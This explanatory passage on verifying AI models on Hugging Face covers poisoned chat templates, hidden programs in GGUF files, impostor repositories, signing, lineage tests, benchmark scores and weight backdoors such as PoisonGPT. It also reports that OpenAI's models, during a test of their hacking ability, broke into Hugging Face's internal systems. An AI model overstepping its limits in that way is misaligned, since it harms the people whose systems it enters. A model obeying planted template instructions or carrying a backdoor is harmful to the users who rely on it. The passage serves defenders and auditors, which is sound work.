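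The hidden program was in Mir2k's files from the start, but the account added the harmful instruction to both templates only on 26 November. Düzgün puts the delay at "days". Head Topics dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November, which would make the delay 12 days for one model and 10 for the other.

Because of the delay, a company that checked the templates in the first week would have found nothing wrong and might have approved the models. If it later updated to the newest version, it would have received the harmful template under a name it had already approved. A check at upload therefore has to be repeated for each new version.

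Hugging Face says that it scans every commit, so the changed templates should have triggered new scans. But none of the scanners it describes evaluates the instructions a template gives the model. All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published his report on 27 November.

The hidden program, by contrast, could have been found from the first day. One file contained it in plain form, followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The other contained a compressed copy without the patterns that antivirus software recognises. A scanner could have flagged both files without recognising the program, because the header of a GGUF file shows where the last tensor ends and both files continued well beyond that point. Applying the safetensors loader's rule against extra data to GGUF files at upload would have stopped both.

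That rule would not have caught timdedid's models, because their attack was entirely in the template. Switching to safetensors would not have helped either, because safetensors repositories keep the same kind of template in a separate file.

Düzgün's figures do not support the more than 2,400 victims in his title because, as he notes in the text, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some of the Mir2k downloads may also have come before 26 November, when there was not yet a command to start the hidden program, and later users were safe unless they ran that command. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below 2,428. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, a Hong Kong press account, that downloads had risen to 2,807 by 29 November and that Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by then.

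Düzgün's scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories, or about 1 in 655,000, but most of those repositories contain no GGUF files. Measured against the roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories that Fogel and colleagues counted in April, the rate is about 1 in 36,000. Both rates include only what the scan could recognise, and it might have missed a disguised template.

Düzgün recommends gguf-radar, a free tool that looks for hidden data and suspicious templates without running the model and can write a clean copy with the same weights. He develops and publishes the tool, so he has an interest in the threat appearing serious, but the code is open and anyone can test it on their own files. The check for extra data uses simple arithmetic and should be reliable. Checking templates is difficult for this tool, as for any text scanner, because a harmful instruction can look much like a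 helpful one.

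## Who published a model and whether its files have changed

When someone calls Heron, the invented contract summariser, "verified", they may be making any of four claims about its files and their publisher, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes are unchanged | Hash | Who made them |
| This key or identity approved them | Signature | Whether it belongs to the company the user has in mind |
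| This account belongs to that organisation | Identity check | Whether an outsider has got into the account |
| These weights derive from the stated base model | Lineage test | What later training added |

An impostor can upload an exact copy of Heron to their own account and sign it with their own key. Because the files are unchanged and the lineage is correct, the copy fails only the identity check.

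### Hashes and pinned commits

A hash function turns a file into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or 16 gigabytes of weights. The same bytes always give the same code, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. A user who has the right code can therefore download the file from anywhere and check that it hasn't changed by computing its hash and comparing the two codes.

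The value of a hash check depends on where the expected hash came from. If a page offers a harmful file together with that file's hash, the two will match. A hash from the developer's own website, or one the user saved on an earlier visit, is more useful, because whoever altered the file would also have to alter that hash for the two to match.

Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, identifies each commit by a hash computed from the folder's contents, the commit message and the previous commit's identifier. For a large file, such as the model's weights, the folder contains a short pointer with the file's hash, so the owner can't change the weights and keep the old identifier.

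To pin a model, a user reviews one version, copies its commit identifier and passes it to the loading function as the `revision`. The library then requests that version every time, even if the owner adds newer ones. Users who pinned the Mir2k models during the first week they were online would not have received the later harmful template, but their files would still have contained the hidden program. Pinning holds back the owner's repairs too, so users have to review newer versions and update the pin periodically. They also rely on the hub to send the right bytes, unless their software recomputes the hashes when the files arrive.

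### Signed commits

A hash does not show who made a file, but a digital signature can. The publisher has two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it shares. The publisher's software uses the private key and a hash of the data to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the private key and for exactly that data.

On Hugging Face, a developer can add a public key to their account and sign each commit on their own computer. The site checks the signature and shows a "verified" badge. Git accepts any author name, so without signatures an attacker could pose as one of a model's maintainers, as *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) warns. Only 132 of the 63,182 model repositories in that study (0.21%) had signed commits.

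Outsiders could not repeat Hugging Face's signature check. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that the site did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers could not use Git's own verification command and had to rely on the site's badges. A badge shows that Hugging Face accepted the signature, so it would be worth little if somebody took control of the site.

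### Trusted Publishers

Companies often upload models automatically from a build service such as GitHub Actions, which runs commands whenever the code changes. The build job needs permission to write to the model repository, and developers have usually given it an access token, a kind of password that works until they revoke it. Anyone who finds a leaked token can upload files to the company's real account.

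In Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), the company announced a replacement on 8 June. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* sets out how it works:

1. In the repository's settings, the owner names the outside project that may publish there, and preferably also the branch and the file of build instructions.
2. When the job runs, the build service issues a short-lived, signed statement with these details.
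3. The job sends the statement to Hugging Face, with the name of the repository it wants to write to.
4. Hugging Face checks the signature, compares the details with the owner's settings and returns a token. The details must match exactly.

The token expires after 60 minutes and works only for that repository. Hugging Face attributes uploads made with it to a system user and adds a reference to the job, so a reader can trace a file to the job that uploaded it.

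None of this checks the contents of the upload. PyPI, the public library of Python packages, has a similar scheme, and its *Security model* page warns that the scheme does not address whether somebody modified a package before or after the build. The page adds that a weakness in the build instructions can be as bad as a stolen password. A stranger who changes Alder's build instructions on GitHub could send a harmful version of Heron to Hugging Face by the approved route.

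### Signing the whole folder

For users to check a signature without the hub's help, it has to be distributed with the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, supports a scheme for this. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's release in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format in June.

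Suppose Alder signs Heron this way. The program computes a hash for every file in the folder, including the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template, and writes a list of file names and hashes. It then signs the list and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change. One signature covers the whole folder, even if the weights are split across many files.

*Model transparency*, the project's documentation, describes how a program on the user's side checks a download. The program first tests whether the signature on the list is valid. It then computes the hash of each downloaded file again and compares it with the list. If somebody has added one sentence to Heron's chat template, the weights still match but the template does not, and verification fails. The program also has to reject files that are not on the list, or an attacker could add a new Python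 script without changing anything that Alder signed.

Publishers can sign a model with their own key or with certificates that their company manages. They can also use Sigstore, a free service, so they don't have to protect a key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore ties that identity to a new key created for that signing. It records the signature in a permanent public log.

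The user has to know whose signature to expect. In the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user enters the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that vouches for it. The software can confirm that this identity signed Heron, but the user has to learn from another source, such as Alder's website, that the identity belongs to Alder.

There appears to be no public count of who signs models in 2026. The people behind the OpenSSF format work for Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer, but this does not show how many of those companies' models are signed. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still had "alpha" status, meaning it was at an early stage of development. Signing was probably still rare then, at least among individual uploaders.

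### Look-alike and abandoned names

Most people choose a model by its name. Attackers exploit this by registering a name close to a well-known one, a practice called typosquatting or namesquatting. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face* describes organisation accounts on the site that imitate reputable companies this way.

Imitated model names are hard to detect automatically. On software package sites, a name that differs by one character from a popular one is a warning sign. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that small differences are normal in model names because they include details such as version and size. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B differ by one character, and both are genuine. A detector based only on near matches would therefore flag many genuine models, and making it less sensitive to avoid this would cause it to miss some impostors.

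*Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is probably the source of a count of 1,574 suspect look-alike models on Hugging Face. This is a count of suspicious names, not attacks, because a model with such a name may be a harmless copy or a hobbyist's variant.

An attacker can also take over a model's exact name. When a developer deletes or transfers an account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository under it. Any program that still loads the model by name then receives the attacker's files. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, calls this Model Namespace Reuse. Cloud companies' catalogues also fetch models by name, so Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. It says that anyone who relies on the name alone is still at risk.

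Pinning a commit works well in this case. The attacker's new files cannot have the old commit identifier, so a program that requests the pinned version gets an error. If the attacker has re-uploaded the original history to avoid the error, the program gets the original files. An identity check done before the transfer doesn't help, because it was a check on the previous owner.

### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

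In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as `openai/privacy-filter`. An impostor published a copy as `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

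HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. It found that 504 of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository had names consisting of a first name, a surname and digits, while 153 had names consisting of an adjective, a noun and digits. Only 10 fitted neither pattern. This is strong evidence that the likes were inflated, but HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads, so the number of people who downloaded or ran the files is unknown.

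Comparing all the files in the fake repository with OpenAI's would have exposed it, because the fake had an extra loading script. Comparing only the weights might not have, since an impostor can copy those unchanged. Either comparison required OpenAI's own repository, and a visitor who had found that could have downloaded the model from there.

Pinning would have kept the user on a malicious version whose commands could still be changed from outside the repository. Signed commits and Trusted Publishers would not have revealed the problem either, because both link an upload to an account, and the files did come from the Open-OSS account.

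An OpenSSF signature could have stopped the attack if OpenAI signed its releases and the user's software required a signature from OpenAI. The impostor could have signed the folder under another identity, but the folder would then have failed that check. Software that accepted any valid signature would have accepted the model.

Organisation verification required less from the user than any other check on the publisher. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* reports that Hugging Face verifies organisations through their web domains. An impostor who doesn't control OpenAI's domain should therefore not be able to pass as OpenAI. But visitors have to notice that the verification mark is missing, and many honest uploaders don't have one either. The fake OpenAI page also included reassuring details, such as a link to a PDF of OpenAI's real model card.

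Hugging Face was better placed than its visitors to notice the fraud. It could see that a new account had copied another organisation's recent model card almost word for word, and that nearly all the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns. Some of those accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded the six other repositories with a similar script on 24 April, about two weeks earlier. A search for the web address from which both scripts took their commands would have found the May script, but a search for exact copies of the April script would have missed it because the two had different hashes.

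### Testing whether one model descends from another

Many models on a hub are adapted from a base model that a larger developer released. Hashes can't confirm which base model was used, because even a little further training changes the weights file and therefore its hash. A lineage test instead compares the weights themselves.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently, based on the order of their hidden units. A layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, each with its own row of weights, and their order is arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers, so if two models had separate starts, there is no reason for the fifth unit of one to resemble the fifth unit of the other. Further training of an existing model changes the units but normally leaves them in the same order.

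The test takes the same layer from both models and measures how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, and calculates how closely this pairing follows the original order:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If four units all pair with their counterparts, every d is 0 and r is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared distances are 4, 1, 1 and 4. They add up to 10, so r is 1 − 60 ÷ 60, or 0.

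The test uses r to calculate a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would produce an order at least this close by chance. Finally, it combines the p-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values close to zero. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

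For the 141 unrelated pairs, the theory guarantees that the rate of false alarms equals the threshold the user picks. At a threshold of 1%, one or two of the 141 would look related by chance. The related pairs tested have much smaller p-values, so users can set a far stricter threshold without missing any of them. The rate of misses is less certain, because zero misses in 69 related pairs would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% even if the pairs were independent of each other, and nearly all of them come from the Llama 2 family.

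Similar behavior does not prove that two models share ancestry, and related models can behave differently. When Zhu and colleagues compared the models' predictions instead of their weights, CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more from it than two models with separate origins did. The weights test classifies a model trained from scratch to imitate another's answers as unrelated to it.

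Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged but defeats the first test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second one. In models like Llama, two sets of weights feed each unit, and a shuffle has to move both in the same way or the model breaks. The second test matches up the two models' units using each set of weights separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It still recognised a relative of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced and retrained individual layers.

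The drawback is that the false-alarm rate no longer has a mathematical guarantee. On the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread roughly as chance would predict. In a separate experiment with two nearly identical models trained from different random starts, one of four comparisons gave a p-value of 0.027. A user with a 5% threshold would have wrongly declared those two models related.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a faster test that also works after shuffling. It gives a score near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. Compared with Llama 2, two well-known descendants scored about 0.995 and CodeLlama 0.336, while none of seven unrelated models exceeded 0.0004. The test sets its threshold at the highest score among known unrelated models, so with only seven of them, the lowest false-alarm rate it can formally guarantee is 1 in 8. In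 a small test network, the researchers could also lower a related model's score to the threshold with a 1.5% loss in performance, which a determined thief might accept.

Both methods need the two sets of weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers to a limited number of questions. On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the relationships between models that the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. A user who has downloaded both models has little reason to accept those error rates, because they can use the weight-based methods instead.

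These tests do not show which model came first, so Alder and an impostor with a copy of Heron would get the same result. Determining the order would require upload dates or a dated signature. A descendant may also be less trustworthy than its ancestor, since whoever adapted the model could have added a backdoor.

### When intruders get into the hub

Intruders broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset in July 2026 and obtained several credentials used by its services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the intrusion on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The models had been taking an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later published its findings in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

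Hugging Face stated on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. It also verified that its published software packages, which millions of people use to load models, were clean. In summarizing the statement, SANS Internet Storm Center said that nobody had tampered with the models. Hugging Face had not claimed that, since its investigation was still under way.

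The difference matters because the agents reached Hugging Face's internal network and source control, the system that stores the company's own code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 3,892 of their roughly 17,600 actions fell on 12 July, when they were moving through these systems. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the agents had no write access. Hugging Face's finding may well be correct, but users had to accept it largely on the company's word.

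Independent signatures would have let them check for themselves. An intruder with enough control over a hub could replace a model, its hash and its "verified" badge together. Trusted Publishers would not prevent this, because the hub issues the tokens. But the intruder could not produce Alder's signature for the altered files without Alder's private key or login, which the hub never holds. Anyone who already knew Alder's signing identity could download Heron, verify the signature and find the change.

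This works only if users treat a missing signature as a failure, since an intruder could delete the signature file. An intruder could also put back an old version of Heron with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. Pinning a commit protects users against this if the software also checks the files against that commit. Even without signatures, people who had saved the hashes of their models before 9 July, when the intrusion began, could download the files again and compare the hashes.

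### Valid signatures on harmful models

Publishers normally sign a model at the end of development. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* has them sign when the model is ready for deployment, so the signature protects whatever the files contain by then. Google (2025) states explicitly that users can trust a signed model provided that nobody has compromised the systems that trained it.

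A dishonest publisher can also sign its models. The Mir2k account could have signed its models on the first day and again after it switched on the harmful template, and both signatures would have been valid. Once a malicious file is found, investigators can look up its signature in Sigstore's public log and see which identity made it. That may lead them to other models from the same source, but the log does not warn the first people who download a malicious model.

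Alder is honest, and its signature on Heron is genuine. But the contractor planted the backdoor before anyone computed a hash, so the signature check will pass for every customer who runs it, even though the model is backdoored.

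## What a published test score shows

Before Alder corrected Heron's model card, the card's valid signature covered a score of 91% that belonged to a different model. To check a score, somebody has to run the published weights on the test and mark the answers. Readers often have only the publisher's word that this happened, because model card scores usually come from the author, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*.

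### The old evaluator and Community Evals

Hugging Face used to run an automatic evaluator that tested hosted models. Scores in a repository are plain text, so the evaluator's scores looked the same as ones the owner had typed in. The company therefore introduced the `verifyToken`, a code that marked a score as the evaluator's output. In *Add verifyToken field to verify evaluation results*, the account autoevaluator asked a model's owner to accept the token so that the results would stay listed as verified. Hugging Face's staff also ranked open language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* now describes in the past tense.

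On 4 February 2026 Hugging Face launched a different system, in which each model's repository stores its scores and each test's page collects them into a ranking. The company's *Community Evals* (2026) says that model cards, papers and testing platforms give different scores for the same model, with no single place to compare them.

This kind of test, called a benchmark, is a set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. Its maintainer adds a file named `eval.yaml` to the dataset that holds the questions. The documentation gives an example for Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects. The example file specifies which column holds the question and which holds the correct answer. It also contains the model's instructions, which ask for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and it names another language model, OpenAI's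 o3-mini, as the marker. Two people who run the test from this file should put the same questions to a model in the same way.

The score goes into a short file in the model's repository. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, that file needs only the benchmark, the task and the number. The date, the source, the version of the test, a token and notes on the settings are optional. Anyone can propose a score for any model by opening a pull request, a suggested change that the owner can accept or close. The site displays the score while the request is open.

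| Label | When a score gets it |
|---|---|
| verified | It has a valid token, which means that the evaluation ran in Hugging Face Jobs with Inspect AI |
| community | Somebody has proposed it and the owner has not accepted it |
| leaderboard | It links to the benchmark's page |
| source | It links to logs of the test or to an outside source, such as a paper |

The "community" label shows the status of a proposed score, not the quality of the test. A score from a careful laboratory gets the same label as one from an angry competitor, and according to the documentation, either score loses the label once the owner accepts the proposal.

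Owners also have some control over which scores stay visible. If somebody disputes a proposed score, the owner can close the request, which Hugging Face says removes the score. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* adds that owners can hide results. Benchmark maintainers can also hide models from a ranking, according to Hugging Face. Owners need these powers because anyone could otherwise attach a made-up score to a rival's model, but they can also use them to remove or hide accurate scores that look bad. The site keeps a history of changes, so readers can look for removed scores, but few people choosing a model will do that.

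### What "verified" covers

Hugging Face Jobs runs users' programs on the company's machines, and Inspect AI is an open testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute. A valid token is therefore evidence that a standard tool ran the test on a computer the model's owner doesn't control. This is much better evidence than a typed number, which someone can enter without running the test.

Hugging Face makes stronger claims elsewhere. The launch post says that verified badges prove that the results can be reproduced. *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, written for programmers, says the "verified" field shows whether a result has been "independently verified". The condition in the documentation doesn't fully support either claim. One run doesn't show that a second would give the same result, and the condition doesn't specify who started the run. If the owner may start it, they could run the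 test several times and publish the best result.

A score's file can record the test version, but the documented fields do not include the model version. Suppose Alder gets a verified score for Heron in March and uploads retrained weights in June. Unless somebody removes the score, it stays in the repository beside the untested weights. A careful reader has to compare the score's date with the commit dates.

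Taken literally, the condition for the "verified" label also excludes scores on any benchmark that uses a testing framework other than Inspect AI. Each benchmark specifies one framework, and the documentation's example for a 2026 mathematics contest specifies MathArena. Scores on that benchmark would therefore not qualify, however carefully somebody ran the test.

Hugging Face does not appear to have published a count of verified scores, though counting them would be simple because its API returns the verification status of every entry in a ranking. Verified scores were probably a minority in 2026, since Hugging Face's documentation still described the whole feature as a work in progress and verified scores as a standard it was "building toward".

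### A check mark for the messenger

EvalEval, a coalition of researchers from many institutions, uses a similar mark for a different purpose. Its public database of test results, Every Eval Ever, held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. EvalEval's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that results get the mark if they arrive through a Hugging Face account associated with the submitting organisation. The mark signals that the numbers "come straight from the source".

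If Alder had submitted its original 91% through its own account, the result would have earned EvalEval's check mark. The mark would have been correct, because it shows who reported a number, and Alder did report 91%. A run of the published weights in Hugging Face Jobs would have given about 78%, and that score could have earned Hugging Face's "verified" label, which shows that a run took place. A reader who sees "verified" beside both scores would have to look up the rules to tell them apart.

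Knowing who reported a score is still useful. It stops impostors from publishing flattering results in a laboratory's name, gives readers someone to hold to account, and lets them discount scores that developers report for their own models.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a program that turns the coalition's records into proposed scores on Hugging Face, each with a "source" link to the full record. Before proposing a score, the program checks the scores already in the repository and in open requests, and flags a conflict if the same test has a different score. It initially handled four benchmarks.

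Conflicts of this kind are rare, mainly because few people repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Among the groups of scores that came from more than one organisation, 51.9% diverged by more than the paper's threshold of 5%. People may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the result, so this figure does not mean that half of all scores would fail a second attempt. It does suggest that an unconfirmed score deserves less trust than its apparent precision implies.

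### Tools that change the question

A benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of questions. Giskard, a company that makes testing software, built a scanner that alters a model's inputs and records whether its answers change. In 2023 or soon after, the company connected the scanner to Hugging Face through a bot. According to Giskard, the bot would test a newly uploaded model within minutes, post a report in the repository's discussion area and propose a paragraph on risks and limits for the model card.

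To test robustness, the scanner added typing errors, removed punctuation or put the text in capitals. To test for ethical bias, it swapped words that indicate gender, nationality or religion. To test for performance bias, it searched for groups of inputs, such as sentences with a particular word, on which the model did worse than usual. Its tests for language models also covered invented facts, harmful answers and the disclosure of confidential information. In one of these tests, thousands of repeated control characters drastically changed the answers of a system built to discuss climate reports.

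In *Giskard Bot*, Martial and Xiao applied the scanner to 11 popular models that classify text, for example as positive or negative. Ten had at least one robustness problem, and nine were sensitive to typing errors. In the most popular model, a version of DistilBERT, a few typing errors changed 13% of the predictions. It classified one sentence as positive with 96% confidence, and the misspelled version as negative with 99% confidence. Another model's prediction changed from neutral to negative when the scanner replaced "guy" with "gal".

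Martial and Xiao attribute the effect of typing errors to how a tokenizer splits text. A person reads past "lpve" without noticing the error, but the tokenizer splits it into different pieces than "love", so the model starts from different numbers.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer when the scanner alters a sentence. "ARE YOU BEING REAL?" may express anger where the same words in lowercase express surprise, and a model that judges tone should treat them differently. Martial and Xiao give this example and warn that the scanner can raise false alarms and miss real problems. A clean result carries the same warning. ZeroCommand's *Report for model_name*, a template for the bot's reports, says that the scan found no potential vulnerabilities and names the dataset it used. The name matters because the scanner can only alter sentences in that dataset.

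The bot may well have stopped running. In April 2025 its profile page showed a report on DistilBERT from eight days earlier. A month later the page where users could request a scan was still running, on code that Giskard had not changed for over a year. The company has since moved on to other products. In April 2026, Messiaen and Berenstein wrote in *Announcing Giskard OSS v3* that Giskard had rewritten its software because the old version was built around tables of data, which suited chatbots poorly, and depended on too many other libraries.

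Giskard 3.0.1, current in November 2026, tests language models and agents. A developer describes the system in plain language, and the tool generates hostile requests to test it. Giskard says that only version 2 has the old automatic scan for performance, bias and robustness problems, and that it does not plan to add the scan to version 3. Users can still install version 2 and scan a model themselves, but Giskard no longer updates that version's documentation.

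Newer tools also miss many weaknesses. Giskard built a banking assistant with 17 known weaknesses and tried four testing tools on it. Giskard's own tool found ten, Claude Code found seven, Garak two and Promptfoo one. All four missed six of the 17. Giskard designed the assistant and sells the winning tool, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, but the six misses count against its own product too. Giskard could also check the results against a list of weaknesses it had planted, and no such list exists for a stranger's model.

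### The same model under other settings

Two people can run the same benchmark on the same weights and get very different scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One was 63.7 and the other was 48.8. The scores differed because of the evaluation harness, the software that gives the model the questions and marks its answers. Both scores came from real runs, so a label for either would have been accurate.

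A score may also depend on test settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples before the question, the amount of randomness allowed in choosing each word (called temperature), and the maximum length of an answer. Most published results leave these out. Batzner and colleagues found that, averaged across 31 equally weighted reporting formats, only 23% of results recorded the temperature or maximum length. In the study by Reuel and colleagues, 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outside parties had both reported on the same model and test, the developers had recorded 0.0% of the settings and the outside parties 16.6%.

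Even the name of a measurement may be ambiguous. Perplexity is a common measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues show that one program gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 and another gives it 8.79 on the same text. The total prediction error is identical, but the first program averages it over tokens and the second over words. Someone who compared the 8.79 with another model's per-token score would wrongly conclude that Llama was weaker.

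Batzner and colleagues then reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University, and compared the results with the official records question by question. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, and the remaining differences were consistent with the ordinary randomness of generated text. They could not compare results on another benchmark because a change in how the data software ordered rows had caused the same procedure to select different questions.

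In the official record of one reasoning test, the Pythia models' answers were all empty and marked zero. The repeated run produced real answers with low scores, so the official zeros probably came from a fault in the system that served the models. The stored answers revealed the problem, but proof that the run took place would not have. A "source" link to complete logs can therefore be more useful to a careful reader than a "verified" label without them.

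An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On CORE-Bench Hard, replacing one scaffold with another substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. An agent's score therefore applies to the model and scaffold together, and a user who downloads only the model gets only part of the tested system.

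### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Rerunning a test does not correct errors in its answer key. Suppose the key to Alder's contract test is wrong on six of the 100 questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score 94%, and every honest rerun would give the same score. A score of 98% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match the key on at least four questions where the key is wrong.

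A model can score well on a test because the questions, often with their answers, were in its training data. This is called leakage. It can happen by accident, since developers collect training text from all over the internet, including pages that host benchmark datasets. On Hugging Face, the `eval.yaml` file names the column that holds the answers. Some benchmarks require users to log in and request access, which may keep out automatic collectors but does not stop a developer from training on the test to get a better score.

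If Heron was trained on 40 of the 100 test questions and answers all of them correctly, but gets only 65% of the other 60 right, it scores 40 + 39 = 79%. Repeating the test at an outside laboratory or in Hugging Face Jobs would also give 79%. But Heron would get only about 65% right on a customer's contracts, which were not in its training data. Hugging Face acknowledges in its launch post that the new system will not stop anyone from training on test sets.

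Giskard's scans may contain a small example. Martial and Xiao tested four financial news models on Financial PhraseBank, a collection of sentences, using its training portion because it had no separate test portion. FinBERT, which was trained on this collection, showed no performance problems. FinBERT-tone, a similar model trained on other texts, showed eight, including poor results on sentences with "eur" or "finland". Martial and Xiao suggest that this is because FinBERT-tone was trained mostly on American documents, while the test sentences came from news about companies in Helsinki. They may be right, but FinBERT's training data probably also included many of the answers. Separating the two explanations would require testing the models on new sentences about Finnish companies.

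Keeping a test secret prevents most leakage, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions for errors or repeating the test. Writing new questions after a model's release avoids leakage for that model, but testers have to write more for the next one.

### Compressed copies

People who run models at home rarely use the exact weights that the developer tested. They download a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which requires a workstation, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Rounding slightly changes every layer's calculations, and the errors can add up.

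How much a copy loses depends on the method, the number of bits and the task. Perplexity is the usual measure of the damage, but it has the problem with tokens and words that Batzner and colleagues describe, and a small average change can hide a large one on a particular kind of question. The score on the original model's page is therefore only a reasonable first guess for a copy. A GGUF repository with eight versions of a model at different sizes would need eight tests. Each file also has its own chat template, so a copy can answer differently from the original even if the rounding did no harm.

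### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a law firm tries Heron on 300 contracts and finds no serious error. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The chance is 5% when the failure rate is about 0.994%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that Heron fails on fewer than about 1% of contracts.

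Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise it again. Even a 1% limit may leave the firm with many serious errors. A model with a true failure rate of 0.9% has about a 7% chance of passing all 300 trials, and it would then make about 90 serious errors in the next 10,000 contracts.

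The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the firm used ten contracts and reworded each one 30 times, the 30 versions might well succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the firm would have only ten independent trials, and the limit would be 26%.

The limit also holds only if the tested contracts resemble those Heron will process later. Testing 300 employment contracts gives no limit for leases. Even a random sample limits only the average failure rate. Suppose one contract in 200 is a bad scan full of misread letters, and Heron fails on all of these but no others. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, so the firm's conclusion of "below 1%" would be true. But there is a 22% chance that a random sample of 300 contains no bad scans, in which case the firm would see no failures and would not learn that Heron always fails on them. Testers can easily think of misspelled text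 and add it to a test, unlike a trigger that only an attacker knows.

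## Hidden behaviour in the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that a trigger later activates. It does not have to occupy a separate part of the file. Heron's backdoor drops the liability clause from a summary when the contract names one particular insurer. Training stored it in the same weights that make Heron good at summarising.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malicious code. These backdoors also differ from a poisoned chat template, since replacing the template with a clean one would not restore Heron's liability clause.

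A backdoor is hard to tell apart from an ordinary defect, because the difference is whether somebody planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model picks up by itself, for example from photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. Some developers also plant harmless triggers in their own models as fingerprints to help them recognise copies. A detector can therefore show that a model reacts strangely to some input, but not who caused the reaction or why.

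### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* how easily an altered model could reach a hub. They used a published editing method called ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first landed on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in the real name.

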